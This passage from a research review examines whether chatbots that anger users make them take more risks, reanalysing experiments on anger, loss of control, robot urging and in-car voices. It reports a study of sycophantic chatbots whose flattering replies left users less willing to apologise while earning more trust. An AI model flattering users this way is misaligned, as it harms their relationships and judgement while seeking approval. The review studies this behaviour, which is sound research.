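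| Women | No clear difference from men | d = −0.80 (p = 0.044) | d = −0.33 (p = 0.326) |

Only Experiment 1 found a clear effect of anger on participants as a whole. The reported d of 0.31 may even be too low. The test statistic was t = 2.56, with 34 angry people and 72 others, which implies

d = 2.56 × √(1/34 + 1/72) = 0.53.

Either way, the result didn't recur in the next two experiments.

These experiments were too small to settle whether there is a modest effect. For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d, the number of people it needs in each of two groups is roughly

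n = 2 × (2.8 / d)².

Reliably detecting an effect of d = 0.3 takes about 174 people per group. Experiment 2 had about 32 per group, enough to reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.7 or larger. It found no main effect, but a single experiment this small provides only weak evidence, whether or not it finds an effect.

The check on people's emotions in Experiment 1 was even smaller. Only 14 randomly selected participants, about five per group, rated their feelings again at the end. The angry group was clearly angrier than the other two, but the sad group wasn't clearly sadder than the angry group. Because the sad participants gambled much like the neutral ones, Ferrer and colleagues concluded that anger, not bad feeling in general, had made people bolder. That conclusion holds only if the sad participants were properly sad. The result also fits the arousal theory, since sadness isn't very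 arousing and the odds in the balloon task were unknown. Including a fear group might have distinguished the two theories.

In the later experiments, most participants answered the final emotion questions, so the researchers can be more confident that their methods made people angry. Compared with the neutral groups, anger rose by d = 3.16 in Experiment 2 and d = 1.72 in Experiment 3. These increases are very large, but average risk-taking hardly changed.

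Ferrer and colleagues then pooled the three experiments, comparing only the angry and neutral groups. The average effect was d = 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.65. The data are therefore reasonably compatible with a moderate increase in risk-taking, no change or a small decrease.

### Men and women

Anger appeared to make men take more risks, with a pooled effect of 0.54 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.94). Its pooled effect on women was unclear, at −0.21 (−0.93 to 0.52). The difference between the sexes was statistically significant (p = 0.042). Ferrer and colleagues also cite a 2004 experiment in which anger increased risk-taking among men but not women when they chose between a guaranteed sum and a gamble.

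Men and women reported similar increases in anger in the second and third experiments, so the difference in risk-taking wasn't due to men getting angrier. Ferrer and colleagues suggest that women may feel less control when angry, or that aggression had worse consequences for women than for men over human evolution. The first suggestion would reconcile the result with the appraisal-tendency framework, under which an angry person who doesn't feel in control should not become bolder. But the researchers couldn't test it, because they measured anger and sadness, not certainty or control. Without such measurements, researchers could use the framework to explain almost any difference between men and women after the fact.

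The pattern also varied between experiments. Experiment 1 showed no clear difference between the sexes. In Experiment 2, the difference came mainly from angry women becoming more cautious, and in Experiment 3 from angry men becoming bolder. Women who reported more anger took fewer risks in Experiment 2, but women's anger and risk-taking were unrelated in Experiment 3. The pooled analysis included at most 124 men and 102 women, so chance could easily produce this much variation. A real sex difference remains plausible, given the earlier experiment, but its size is very uncertain.

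Gender would also be a poor predictor of what an individual will do. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2025), Lerner said that for most decisions "there's more variation within each gender than between genders". A company would therefore have little reason to warn only its male customers not to drive after an infuriating chat.

### Losing control of a computer

People in the balloon experiments were angry about events from their own lives. *The effects of subjective loss of control on risk-taking behavior* (Beisswingert, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) used a computer game that stopped responding properly, which is closer to a frustrating chatbot.

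Players had to spot a pattern and click the point on a circle where the next object would appear. They earned more for more accurate clicks. After four normal rounds, the software started misplacing the clicks of a randomly chosen half of the players. Each click registered at a random point within 3.5 degrees either side of the real one at first, then within 10, 30, and finally 90 degrees. In a pilot with 44 students, those with misplaced clicks felt they had lost control and blamed causes outside themselves.

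In the first main experiment, with 84 students in Germany, average anger after the game was 2.23 on a scale from 0 to 4 for players with misplaced clicks and 0.80 for the others (d = 1.29). Players then faced a circle of 23 or 31 sectors, one or two of which hid a "devil". They could choose any number of sectors and earned money for each safe one, but they lost all their earnings from that round if they hit a devil. The angrier group chose 44% of the sectors on average and the control group 40%, a difference of about one sector per round.

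That difference corresponds to d = 0.36. The reported one-tailed p-value was 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A two-tailed test would give about 0.105.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 125 students in China. Misplaced clicks again made people angrier (1.22 compared with 0.32). The angrier group again chose slightly more sectors (38% compared with 35%), but this difference wasn't statistically significant (one-tailed p = 0.116). The paper gives d as 0.037, but its test statistic and group sizes imply about 0.2.

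Combining the two experiments, with more weight on the larger one, gives a d of about 0.27 and a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.54. By this rough calculation, losing control of the game probably made people somewhat bolder, but it may have had no effect.

Beisswingert and colleagues give more weight to a different result. In a statistical model, the misplaced clicks predicted anger, and anger predicted risk-taking. The *indirect effect*, the product of these two links, was 0.15 in Germany and 0.06 in China. It was statistically significant in both countries, though in China only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.039). However, the researchers randomised the clicks but not the anger, so anger may predict risk-taking because people who get angry at a faulty game also tend to like gambling.

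Players with misplaced clicks had probably also earned less in the first game. Some may have gambled to win the money back, and would have done so even if they hadn't been angry. The returns customer, who is 90 dollars short, might trade shares for the same reason.

Whom people blame may matter as much as the loss of control. Beisswingert and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who lost control because the task was too difficult for them took *fewer* risks afterwards. A user who thinks "this chatbot is useless" and one who thinks "I'm no good at this" might therefore react in opposite ways to the same failed conversation. A test that averaged their choices could find no effect even if the chatbot had changed both users' choices.

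### Two reviews with different answers

Because single experiments are so small, researchers combine their results statistically in a *meta-analysis*, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Two recent meta-analyses cover much the same question, but their results for anger conflict.

*The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers, 2022) combined 28 experimental studies. According to Lu and colleagues' summary of the results, anger made people more willing to choose risky and uncertain options, but there was no evidence that fear, sadness or positive emotions had an effect.

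Marini (2023), in *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab*, analysed 114 effects from 26 articles and found no average effect of anger, sadness or happiness on financial risk-taking. Fear made people slightly more cautious.

The reviews' results may differ partly because they covered different decisions. Marini included only financial risks, whereas Bartholomeyczik and colleagues looked at decisions under risk and uncertainty more generally. Marini's 114 effects also average more than four per article, so how to count and weight several results from the same experiment could matter a good deal.

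The two reviews are closer than they appear if we compare angry people with fearful people. Suppose angry people take risks at a level of 55, fearful people at 45 and calm people somewhere in between. If the calm level is 46, anger appears to have a large effect and fear almost none, while a calm level of 54 would reverse this. Small errors in estimating the calm level could therefore change which emotion seems to matter without changing the gap between anger and fear. This would fit Kugler and colleagues' lottery results as well. It would also make the effects of chatbots harder to predict, because a polite chatbot leaves users calm, not afraid, so the relevant comparison is between angry and calm people.

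The two reviews offer little evidence on when anger affects risk-taking. Bartholomeyczik and colleagues tested whether the effects of emotions depended on factors such as real financial consequences or the presence of other people, and found no such differences. They suggest that small samples and varied results may be the reason, so this isn't good evidence that the effects are the same across conditions. Marini found that, in studies with real payments, emotions increased risk-taking more in more individualist countries. Beisswingert and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect in Germany than in China, which is consistent with this, but two groups of students are too few to test it.

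*Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) describes a larger experiment, which used film clips to induce emotions in 7,000 online participants and had real stakes and a detailed analysis plan written in advance. If its six groups were equal in size, each comparison could detect effects as small as d = 0.12. But the experiment combined anger with sadness and disgust in a single condition, so it can't show the effect of anger alone. That would require an experiment of the same size with separate groups for anger, fear and calm.

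### A replication with 780 people

Lu, Efendić and Feldman's study was a *registered report*, meaning that reviewers approved the methods before the researchers collected any data. This makes it harder for researchers to choose an analysis for its results. They combined Lerner and Keltner's first three studies into one online survey of 780 Americans and raised the epidemic's death toll from 600 to 600,000, since 600 deaths might have seemed few after Covid-19.

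The researchers measured how angry, fearful, happy and hopeful people generally were. They didn't make anyone angry, and they left out Study 4, which they thought better suited to a controlled laboratory. Their results are therefore about temperament and, whether positive or negative, wouldn't show what a burst of anger does.

According to the published summary, the framework had support for general optimism about risk but not for *risk preference*, the choice between the safe and risky programmes. Angrier people did lean towards the gamble, though the summary could easily be read as meaning that anger had nothing to do with the choice. The framework failed on risk preference because fearful people didn't lean away from the gamble.

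Anger was only weakly linked to risk preference. The simple correlation was 0.10, which means that differences in anger account for about 1% of the variation in people's choices. The researchers had set 0.12 as the smallest correlation they would consider interesting. A reviewer asked them to discuss their results in relation to that threshold instead of concentrating on statistical significance (public review record for Chambers (2024), *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*). The link looked stronger after the analysis took fear and happiness into account. Each extra point on the four-point anger scale went with a shift of about 0.42 points towards the risky programme, on a scale from 1 to 6.

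The same adjustment changes the optimism result even more. Participants estimated how likely they were, compared with similar people, to experience each of 23 events, such as winning an award or having a heart attack. Without the adjustment, angrier people were slightly less optimistic, with a correlation of −0.15. They were more optimistic only when the analysis compared people with the same levels of fear and happiness.

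Both figures are correct. The adjusted figure estimates the effect of anger alone, which is what the framework is about, while the unadjusted figure describes angry people as they are. Angry people in the survey also tended to be more fearful (a correlation of 0.54) and less happy (−0.47). A chatbot that upsets someone may likewise produce a mixture of feelings. Users of Ludlage's rude chatbot were more nervous as well as angrier, and if the framework is right, these two feelings would have opposite effects on their decisions.

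Participants generally rated themselves less likely than similar people to suffer bad events such as accidents, illness and theft. After the adjustment, angrier people were less confident of this than others were, but more optimistic about good events, such as doubling their income. So an angry temperament doesn't seem to make people feel safer from harm. If anger makes people reckless, attraction to possible gains may explain it better than blindness to danger, although the survey can't rule out that sudden rage works differently.

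### Anger about the decision itself

Almost all of the experiments above are about incidental anger, which carries over from one event to an unrelated choice. But users often have to make decisions about the thing that angered them. The returns customer, for example, may have to decide whether to give the same shop their bank details.

Ferrer and Ellis (2021), in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, tested whether integral and incidental anger have the same effects. They pooled eight experiments with 5,336 people in all. They kept the emotion the same and varied only whether the risk participants judged afterwards matched the source of the emotion.

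Incidental anger made people see less risk, as the appraisal-tendency framework predicts, but integral anger made them see more. Even when incidental and integral emotions shifted risk perception in the same direction, the integral effect was larger.

By this logic, a user who is angry with a chatbot might underestimate the danger of driving fast but overestimate the danger of trusting the chatbot. Some of that wariness could be sensible, since a chatbot that has just given several wrong answers may well give another. It could also be harmful if, for example, the user ignored sound medical advice because the chatbot had been rude about their diet. A test that offered only a gambling game after the chat would not detect this change in trust.

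Ferrer and Ellis measured perceptions and intentions, but not behaviour. Seeing more risk also doesn't always make an angry person more careful. One participant in Cox and colleagues' study wanted to defy a bossy chatbot despite agreeing with its advice, and someone can want to do that without misjudging any risk.

### How large and how general the effect looks

Direct comparisons of angry and calm people found average effects of about 0.17 in the balloon experiments and 0.27 in the loss-of-control experiments. If the true figure is around 0.2, a randomly chosen angry person would take more risk than a randomly chosen calm one about 56% of the time. Both intervals include zero, and the average effect of anger in Marini's larger collection of results is about zero. A small increase in risk-taking therefore seems more likely than a large one, and no average increase remains a serious possibility.

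The effect of an ordinary chatbot would probably be smaller, because these experiments made people much angrier than most chatbots do. In Ferrer and colleagues' third experiment, anger rose by d = 1.72 and risk-taking by 0.16, or 0.09 for each unit of anger. In the German loss-of-control experiment, the figures were 1.29 and 0.36, or 0.28 per unit. Cox and colleagues' blunt chatbot raised anger by 0.70 compared with the polite one. If risk-taking rises in proportion to anger, the blunt chatbot would raise it by between

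0.70 × 0.09 = 0.06 and 0.70 × 0.28 = 0.20.

By the earlier formula, researchers would need about 390 people per group to detect the upper figure reliably and more than 4,000 to detect the lower one. The proportional assumption is a guess, since mild irritation may have no effect on risk-taking until it passes some threshold. The German figure also includes any other effects of the faulty game, such as leaving people short of money.

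The effect may also fade quickly. In their first balloon experiment, Ferrer and colleagues reminded participants partway through of the event they had written about, to stop the emotion from wearing off. The returns customer might stay angry by going over the argument all the way home, or might forget it within minutes.

The evidence that anger increases risk-taking is strongest for young men who are angry about one thing and then gamble on something unrelated and impersonal. It is much weaker for women and older people, since the balloon and loss-of-control experiments relied almost entirely on students and other young adults. The experiments so far suggest that anger can make people more cautious when the risk lies in another person's choice or in whatever caused the anger.

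## How later risky behaviour is defined and traced to an emotion

An angry customer who overtakes a lorry on the way home may have underestimated the danger, or may have seen it clearly and cared less than usual. Most risky overtakes end safely. To find out whether a chatbot made someone's driving more dangerous, a researcher has to choose whether to measure the driver's judgement of the danger, their concern about it, the risky driving itself or its outcome, and then show that the anger was responsible.

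### Perception, preference, behaviour and outcome

*Risk perception* is how likely or how bad a person thinks a loss would be. *Risk preference* is how much risk they are willing to accept, *risk-taking* is what they do, and the *outcome* is what happens as a result.

Suppose the true chance of a crash is 1 in 1,000. When calm, the customer estimates it correctly and overtakes only if the chance is below 1 in 5,000, so they stay back. Anger could lower their estimate to 1 in 10,000, which is a change in perception. Or it could leave their estimate the same but raise the limit they accept to 1 in 500, which is a change in preference. They overtake in both cases, so roadside camera footage wouldn't show which change had occurred. But telling them the true odds would stop them only if their estimate had changed.

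Even then, only 1 in 1,000 such overtakes ends in a crash. If anger doubled that chance, researchers would need about 23,500 overtakes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is one reason they usually study choices instead of accidents.

The word "risk" also has more than one meaning. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) note in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* that economists usually define risk as the variance of monetary outcomes, or how widely possible payoffs spread around their average. Psychologists and clinicians often mean behaviour that could do harm. A volatile share with a high average return is risky in the economists' sense but may still be a sensible purchase. A safety test is about possible harm, but many of the games researchers use reward people for taking some risk.

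### The best number of pumps

The balloon task is a good example. In the version that Ferrer and colleagues used, a balloon could take at most 64 pumps. The first pump had a 1 in 64 chance of bursting it, the second a 1 in 63 chance if the balloon had survived the first, and so on. The chance of surviving three pumps is therefore

63/64 × 62/63 × 61/62 = 61/64,

because the numbers in between cancel out. By the same reasoning, the chance of surviving k pumps is (64 − k)/64. At five cents a pump, a player who plans to stop after k pumps can expect to earn, in cents,

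5k × (64 − k)/64.

| Planned pumps | Chance of survival | Earnings if it survives | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | $0.50 | 42 cents |
| 20 | 69% | $1.00 | 69 cents |
| 32 | 50% | $1.60 | 80 cents |
| 44 | 31% | $2.20 | 69 cents |
| 54 | 16% | $2.70 | 42 cents |

Expected earnings peak at 32 pumps. Participants averaged about 23, 22 and 18 pumps in the three experiments on balloons that didn't burst, so most of them could have expected to earn more by taking more risk. In the third experiment, angry men averaged 19.7 pumps and earned $9.11, while calm men averaged 14.5 pumps and earned $6.96. Anger seems to have helped the men earn more in this game, but Ferrer and colleagues point out that the result would be reversed in a task that rewarded caution.

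Someone who hates losing might also reasonably stop at 20, which costs 11 cents in expected earnings but raises the chance of keeping the money from 50% to 69%. So extra pumps are risk-taking, but we can't call them a harm without knowing where the player started and what they wanted.

The two meanings of risk conflict within the game. The chance of a burst rises with every pump, but the spread of the payoffs is largest at 48 pumps, with a standard deviation of about $1.04. By 60 pumps the standard deviation has fallen to about 73 cents, because the player will almost certainly get nothing.

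Ferrer and colleagues scored risk-taking by earnings as well as pumps. Expected earnings rise with the number of pumps up to 32 and then fall, so the earnings half of the score would make a reckless player look more cautious. This probably mattered little in their experiments, where few people pumped more than 32 times, but it would matter in a test designed to detect recklessness.

Researchers can change the game so that extra risk costs money. If the balloon takes at most 20 pumps, the best plan is to stop at 10, which earns 25 cents on average, while stopping at 15 earns about 19. Once calm players had learned to stop near 10, any extra pumps by angry players would measurably lower their average earnings.

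### Whether the games predict real risks

Ferrer and colleagues cite studies in which balloon scores predicted smoking, drinking, drug use and gambling. A larger study by Frey and colleagues gives less reason for confidence in these scores. They tested 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin for a day each. Of the 39 measures, 22 were questionnaire scores, such as how willing people said they were to take risks. Nine were scores from games, including the balloon task, and eight covered real activities such as smoking and gambling.

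On average, the game scores correlated at only 0.08 with each other and 0.03 with the real activities. A correlation of 0.03 accounts for about a thousandth of the differences between people. Questionnaire scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the real activities, at 0.13, perhaps partly because people reported both themselves. When the researchers ranked everyone on each game and averaged each person's ranks, the averages were close to what random rankings would have produced.

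Game scores were also less stable over time. When 109 people repeated the tests six months later, their game scores correlated with their earlier ones at 0.46 on average, compared with 0.68 for the questionnaires. The gap between games and other measures persisted after correcting for this low reliability. Frey and colleagues suggest that the usual payments may be too small to engage people.

Later evidence is similar. Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021), in *The Robot Made Me Do It*, found a correlation of 0.06 between how much people pumped the balloon and how willing they said they were to take risks. Bagnari de Seabra (2024), in *AI and Decision-Making Under Risk*, a master's dissertation at the Catholic University of Portugal, found a correlation of −0.04 between a questionnaire on avoiding risk and a similar card game. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in the *Journal of Economic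 Perspectives*, noted a lack of research on whether measures of risk preference predict how people's lives turn out.

A game that is bad at ranking people may still detect a temporary change in them. Frey and colleagues think the games may capture passing states instead of a stable trait, which is what an experiment on anger needs to measure. But two extra pumps in the balloon task may not mean more dangerous driving. Ferrer and colleagues accept that it isn't clear whether changing people's responses to the task would change their everyday risk-taking. A company that wants to know about driving should probably measure driving, at least in a simulator.

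Experiments that use noisy games also need more participants. If random noise accounts for half of the variance in scores, a true effect of d = 0.30 appears as 0.30 × √0.5, or about 0.21, and a study needs twice as many people to detect it.

### Splitting an effect into two routes

Suppose several hundred customers are randomly assigned to chat with a rude or a polite returns chatbot, and then play the balloon task. The group with the rude chatbot ends up 15 points angrier than the other group and pumps 2 more times per balloon. Those 2 extra pumps are the *total effect* of the rudeness.

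Mediation analysis divides this total into a part that goes through the anger and a part that doesn't. The first step is the effect of the chatbot on anger, which is 15 points. The second is the relationship between anger and pumping among people who had the same chatbot. Say that each extra point of anger goes with 0.1 extra pumps. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 pumps. The remaining 0.5 pumps are the *direct effect*, which covers every other route, such as trying to win back the 90 dollars. In this simple model,

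total effect = direct effect + indirect effect
2 = 0.5 + (15 × 0.1).

The total effect can be zero even when the anger has an effect. If the rude chatbot also made people nervous, and the nervousness cut their pumping by 2, that would offset the increase from anger and the two groups would pump equally. A developer who cares only about what users end up doing could stop investigating at that point, unless different users had reacted in opposite ways.

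Many studies don't test whether the reported emotion explains the later behaviour, or have too few participants to do so. Ferrer and colleagues, for example, didn't test whether reported anger explained the difference between men and women, because their experiments were too small.

### Why random assignment isn't enough

Participants are randomly assigned to an output but not to a level of anger, as in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment with a clingy companion chatbot. The 15 points and the 2 pumps are therefore trustworthy estimates. The 0.1 is less trustworthy because it comes from comparing angrier and calmer people within each group, who may have differed before the chat.

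Suppose half of the customers are impulsive. With either chatbot, impulsive people end up 20 points angrier than the others and pump 2 more times, but their anger does not affect their pumping. If nothing else varies within each chatbot's group, each extra point of anger will go with 2/20 = 0.1 extra pumps. The analysis will then give an indirect effect of 1.5 pumps, as before, even though calming every customer would not change how much they pump.

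Researchers can adjust for impulsiveness, age, tiredness or a liking for gambling, but only if they think to measure them beforehand. Noisy anger ratings usually cause the opposite error. They make the 0.1 too small, so researchers will attribute some of the anger's effect to the direct route.

### Calming half of the angry users

A better test is to change the anger itself. After the chat, the researchers could give a random half of each group a calming exercise and have the other half wait for the same length of time. These invented results would support the anger explanation:

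| Chatbot and next step | Anger | Pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Rude, then waiting | 70 | 24 |
| Rude, then calming | 60 | 23 |
| Polite, then waiting | 55 | 22 |
| Polite, then calming | 50 | 21.5 |

The calming exercise lowers anger by 10 points and pumping by 1 pump in the rude group, and by 5 points and half a pump in the polite group. Both work out to 0.1 pumps per point of anger, and this time the estimate comes from random assignment. If impulsiveness had been the explanation, the exercise would have lowered anger without changing pumping. If the exercise had simply made people sleepy, it would probably have reduced pumping about equally in both groups, even though the polite group had less anger to lose.

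The exercise could be a conversation like the one Li and Shih used, in which a chatbot helped people rethink an infuriating event at work. For drivers, *Improving driver emotions with affective strategies* describes a simulator study that compared ambient light, a visual notification, a voice assistant and an "Empathic Assistant". The researchers had made half of the 60 participants angry and the other half sad.

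The researchers randomise the exercise and not the anger, so the exercise could affect risk-taking for reasons other than lower anger. Its soothing voice might remind people to be careful, or hint at what the study expects. The design also needs a large sample. If the exercise lowered anger by d = 0.5, and each unit of anger raised risk-taking by 0.2, risk-taking would fall by only d = 0.1. Detecting that reliably takes about 1,570 people in each of the two groups being compared, far more than any of the balloon experiments had.

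Researchers could also vary the other possible causes. They could refund the 90 dollars to a random half of the customers just before the game, which would remove the motive to win it back. Or they could compare anger from a chatbot with anger from a film. If both raised pumping by the same amount per point of anger, lost money and distrust of machines would be less likely explanations.

### Risk-taking on advice

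A machine can also change how much risk people take by telling them what to do. Hanoch and colleagues had 180 psychology students, 154 of them women, play the balloon task alone, beside a silent robot, or beside a robot that urged them on. The robot was a Pepper, a humanoid about 1.2 metres tall. The robot that urged players on made a remark such as "Why did you stop pumping?" when they stopped before 50 pumps or burst a balloon.

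The median number of pumps was 1.23 times as high among students with the urging robot as among those who played alone, and the median number of bursts was 1.38 times as high. The silent robot made no clear difference. Students who played alone also pumped less after a burst, while those with the urging robot didn't, which suggests that its encouragement outweighed their own experience of the burst.

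But they also earned about 20% more. Each balloon could take up to 128 pumps at a penny each, so the best plan was to stop at 64, which earns 32 pence on average. Stopping at 50 earns 30.5 pence. The robot was therefore pressing cautious players towards a nearly ideal number of pumps, which raised their expected earnings.

The tiny p-values for the extra pumps probably overstate the evidence, because the analysis appears to treat pumps as independent random events even though some people pump much more than others. The comparison of earnings, which had a p-value of 0.01, doesn't have this problem.

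Hanoch and colleagues didn't measure emotion, so irritation could have contributed to the result. Any irritation was probably mild, since students rated the urging robot about as favourably as the silent one (3.40 and 3.34 out of 5). Obedience, embarrassment or trust in the robot's judgement would explain the result more easily than anger.

### A chatbot in the Bomb Task

Bagnari de Seabra tested a chatbot in the Bomb Risk Elicitation Task, a card game with the same arithmetic as Ferrer and colleagues' balloon task. Players choose how many of 64 cards to turn over. Each card pays 20 cents, but one hidden card wipes out the round's winnings, so turning over 32 gives the highest average winnings. A random half of the participants could consult GPT-4o, which had instructions to ask about their attitude to risk and give rational advice. Everyone played two rounds, and a raffle decided who received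 their winnings.

| Average cards chosen | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 26.2 | 23.4 |
| With the chatbot | 28.0 | 28.4 |

The chatbot made no clear difference in the first round. In the second, only people without it became more cautious, mainly those who had won nothing in the first. The difference of 5 cards was statistically significant (p = 0.038). Again, the extra risk was worth taking on average, since a player who turns over 28 cards can expect €3.15, compared with €2.95 for 23.

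One possible explanation is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people who share a decision feel less to blame if it goes badly. Bagnari de Seabra looked for this with a questionnaire about whether people think they or outside forces control their lives, but the answers to its four questions were too inconsistent to support a conclusion. The chatbot might instead have made people more confident in their choices.

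A simpler explanation is that people followed the advice. In the second round, about 25% of participants who had the chatbot chose exactly 32 cards, compared with 5% of participants without it. Someone who has learned the best number has little reason to change it after one unlucky round, whoever they think is responsible.

The effect may also be smaller than reported. Bagnari de Seabra excluded seven people as outliers because they had chosen more than 52 cards. The group sizes imply that six of the seven had played without the chatbot, so the exclusion removed risk-taking players almost entirely from that group. The published averages imply that the seven chose about 45 cards per round. If they chose similarly in both rounds, including them would shrink the second-round difference from 5 cards to between 3 and 4.

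A study of an insulting chatbot has to rule out these other routes. The chatbot should give no hints about how to play the later game. The researchers could also vary tone and advice separately, so that some people get a rude chatbot that recommends caution and others a polite one that recommends boldness. Bagnari de Seabra suggests asking people how confident they are before they see the result, and how responsible they feel for it, which would take seconds.

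### Car voices and drivers' moods

*Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State* (Jonsson, Nass and colleagues, 2005) separated the effect of mood from that of words by randomly assigning each driver a mood and a voice while keeping the words the same. Forty drivers watched five minutes of either happy or upsetting film clips, then played a driving game while a recorded passenger called Chris made 36 remarks, such as "How do you think that the car is performing?" Half of each group heard the remarks in an energetic, happy voice, and half in a subdued, sad one.

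Drivers had fewer than half as many accidents when the voice matched their mood as when it didn't. Upset drivers did better with the subdued voice, and happy drivers with the energetic one. The script was the same for everyone, so both voices would have scored the same on any test of the text alone.

The evidence is weak, with about ten drivers in each combination and a p-value of almost exactly 0.05. The upset drivors also had somewhat more accidents overall than the happy ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The mood questionnaire covered fear, sadness, guilt and revulsion, but not anger.

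More accidents don't necessarily mean more risk-taking, either. Jonsson and colleagues think that people find it easier to attend to a voice that matches their mood, which would leave more attention for the road. Drivers with a mismatched voice felt less alert and tended to react more slowly to a horn, though the delay wasn't statistically significant. An annoying assistant could therefore cause a crash by distracting a driver who had no wish to take risks. To distinguish distraction from risk-taking, researchers would have to record speed and following distance as well as crashes.

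What the voice tells the driver may matter too. Jonsson and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, *Don't Blame me I am Only the Driver*, in which a voice commented on people's bad driving. The comments clearly helped only when they blamed the road conditions rather than the driver.

### Hostile emails after blaming ChatGPT

Some later behaviour is risky because of how it affects other people. For example, a manager who sends a furious email may lose a good employee. In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) asked supervisors in the United States to work with GPT-4o on two tasks about a struggling toy company. They randomly assigned participants to praise its answers, blame it for them, express anger at it, or stay neutral. Each participant then wrote to an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who had forgotten a critical product test.

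Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion than emails from people who had praised it, with average ratings of 2.21 and 1.38. The difference is a d of roughly 0.7 if the two groups were about the same size. Emails from those who had blamed it were also more hostile (2.08 compared with 1.21) and expressed more disappointment. To exclude emails that an AI had written, the researchers hid a white-text instruction to use the word "oblivious" and removed the 19 emails that contained it.

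This is evidence that the way people treat a chatbot can affect how they treat a colleague a few minutes later, but it is weak evidence that anger is the cause. The participants expressed blame because the researchers told them to, and may not have felt any. They had also just practised writing disappointed messages and could have continued in the same style. The paper reports a clear difference only between blame and praise, so the praise may have made people kinder as much as the blame made them harsher. People told to express anger didn't clearly differ from the others.

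A chatbot that provokes its users might produce a similar carry-over, but Bernays and colleagues didn't test that. Their participants varied how they treated ChatGPT, and a safety test would instead have to vary how the chatbot treats its users.

### Flattery and unmade apologies

Pleasant replies can also affect what people do afterwards. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on sycophancy with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds of messages.

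The flattering replies made people less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. Willingness fell by 28% and 21% in the imagined quarrels and by 10% in the real ones. People also became more convinced they were in the right. Yet they rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again, so a satisfaction survey would have favoured the replies that made them less willing to repair their relationships.

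These are intentions, and someone who feels vindicated may still apologise later. The comparison also has the problem that Tappin noted, because the unflattering replies in the imagined quarrels sided against the user. The gap therefore includes the effect of criticism as well as flattery.

The paper's results suggest that the content of the replies mattered more than their emotional tone. In one experiment, which varied warmth separately from agreement, a friendly, human-like style made no significant difference to people's willingness to make up. In another, it didn't matter whether people thought the reply came from a human or an AI. An exploratory analysis in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. Users may therefore have become less willing to apologise because they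 thought less about the other person, rather than because they felt good.

That difference was not randomly assigned, so something else could explain the result, as with anger that was not randomly assigned. A follow-up could have one chatbot agree with the user while describing how the other person probably felt, and another agree without mentioning the other person. If only the second chatbot made people less willing to apologise, the missing perspective would be the more likely cause. If both did, being told they were right would be enough to make people less willing to apologise.

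## What laboratory experiments can show

Ludlage's rude chatbot made people angry, and the balloon experiments tested whether angry people take more risks. None of these experiments exposed people to a chatbot's reply and then measured the risks they took. A single laboratory experiment could do both, and most of its design decisions would serve to rule out other explanations for the result.

### One complete experiment

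Participants sign up online to try out a shopping assistant. They have to answer six questions about a shop's rules, such as how long customers have to return headphones, and they earn 50 cents for each correct answer. They can ask a chatbot, which is always right. A random draw decides its tone:

- *irritating*: "It's 30 days, as the page in front of you already explains."
- *neutral*: "The return period is 30 days."
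- *calming*: "These rules are easy to lose track of, so take your time. It's 30 days."

Participants then rate their anger and several other emotions, move on to what looks like a separate study, and play the balloon task for real money.

The chatbot is always right because mistakes also frustrate people, perhaps more than tone does. Its accuracy also means everyone can leave the chat with the same three dollars, so no group has losses to win back. The neutral group is the comparison condition. The calming group shows whether a company could do better than neutral. It also provides a further check on the theory, because if anger drives risk-taking, the calmest group should pump the least.

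It is hard to vary the tone of an answer without changing its content. Cox and colleagues compared direct and polite advice, but their direct chatbot gave bare instructions, while the polite one sometimes added a reason, such as better health or a smaller carbon footprint. The reasons, and not just the politeness, may have made people less angry. In the model experiment, the researchers write every answer in all three tones beforehand, at similar lengths, and ask outside readers to list the facts in each version. They drop any answer whose lists don't match. They also run the irritating answers through a toxicity classifier and keep only those that pass, so any anger they measure in response comes from answers the classifier did not flag.

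A live model would be more realistic, but one told to irritate people might start contradicting them, as Ludlage's did. In *The Joint Contribution of Activation and Inhibition in Moderating Carryover Effects*, Fiori and Shuman (2017) were concerned only with producing anger. Their participants had ten seconds to solve each of 15 very hard anagrams while Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring* played in their headphones and increasingly annoyed on-screen messages told them they weren't speaking loudly enough. The control group got easy anagrams, quiet traffic noise and polite progress reports. The procedure takes five minutes and suits a study of anger in general, but a developer couldn't use it to determine whether the messages, the music or the anagrams caused the anger.

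### Hiding the link between the tasks

If participants realise that the chat and the balloon task are part of the same experiment, they could pump more because they think the researchers expect it, which is a demand effect. Or they may notice that the chat made them angry and correct for it, which would hide a real effect.

In *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear*, Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues (2021) angered people with unfair criticism of a short personal essay and promised them a chance to respond. While participants waited for that chance, a different experimenter invited them to take part in what was presented as a separate study on economic decisions. The model experiment could create a similar separation online by using a new page with its own title, consent form and payment.

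The emotion questions could reveal the link to participants or dampen their anger, so a random half of each group answers them only after the balloon task. Comparing the halves will reveal only a large problem, because the difference between the two half-sample effects is twice as uncertain as the overall effect. Detecting a difference as big as the overall effect would take four times as many people as detecting the effect itself.

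### Choosing the analysis in advance

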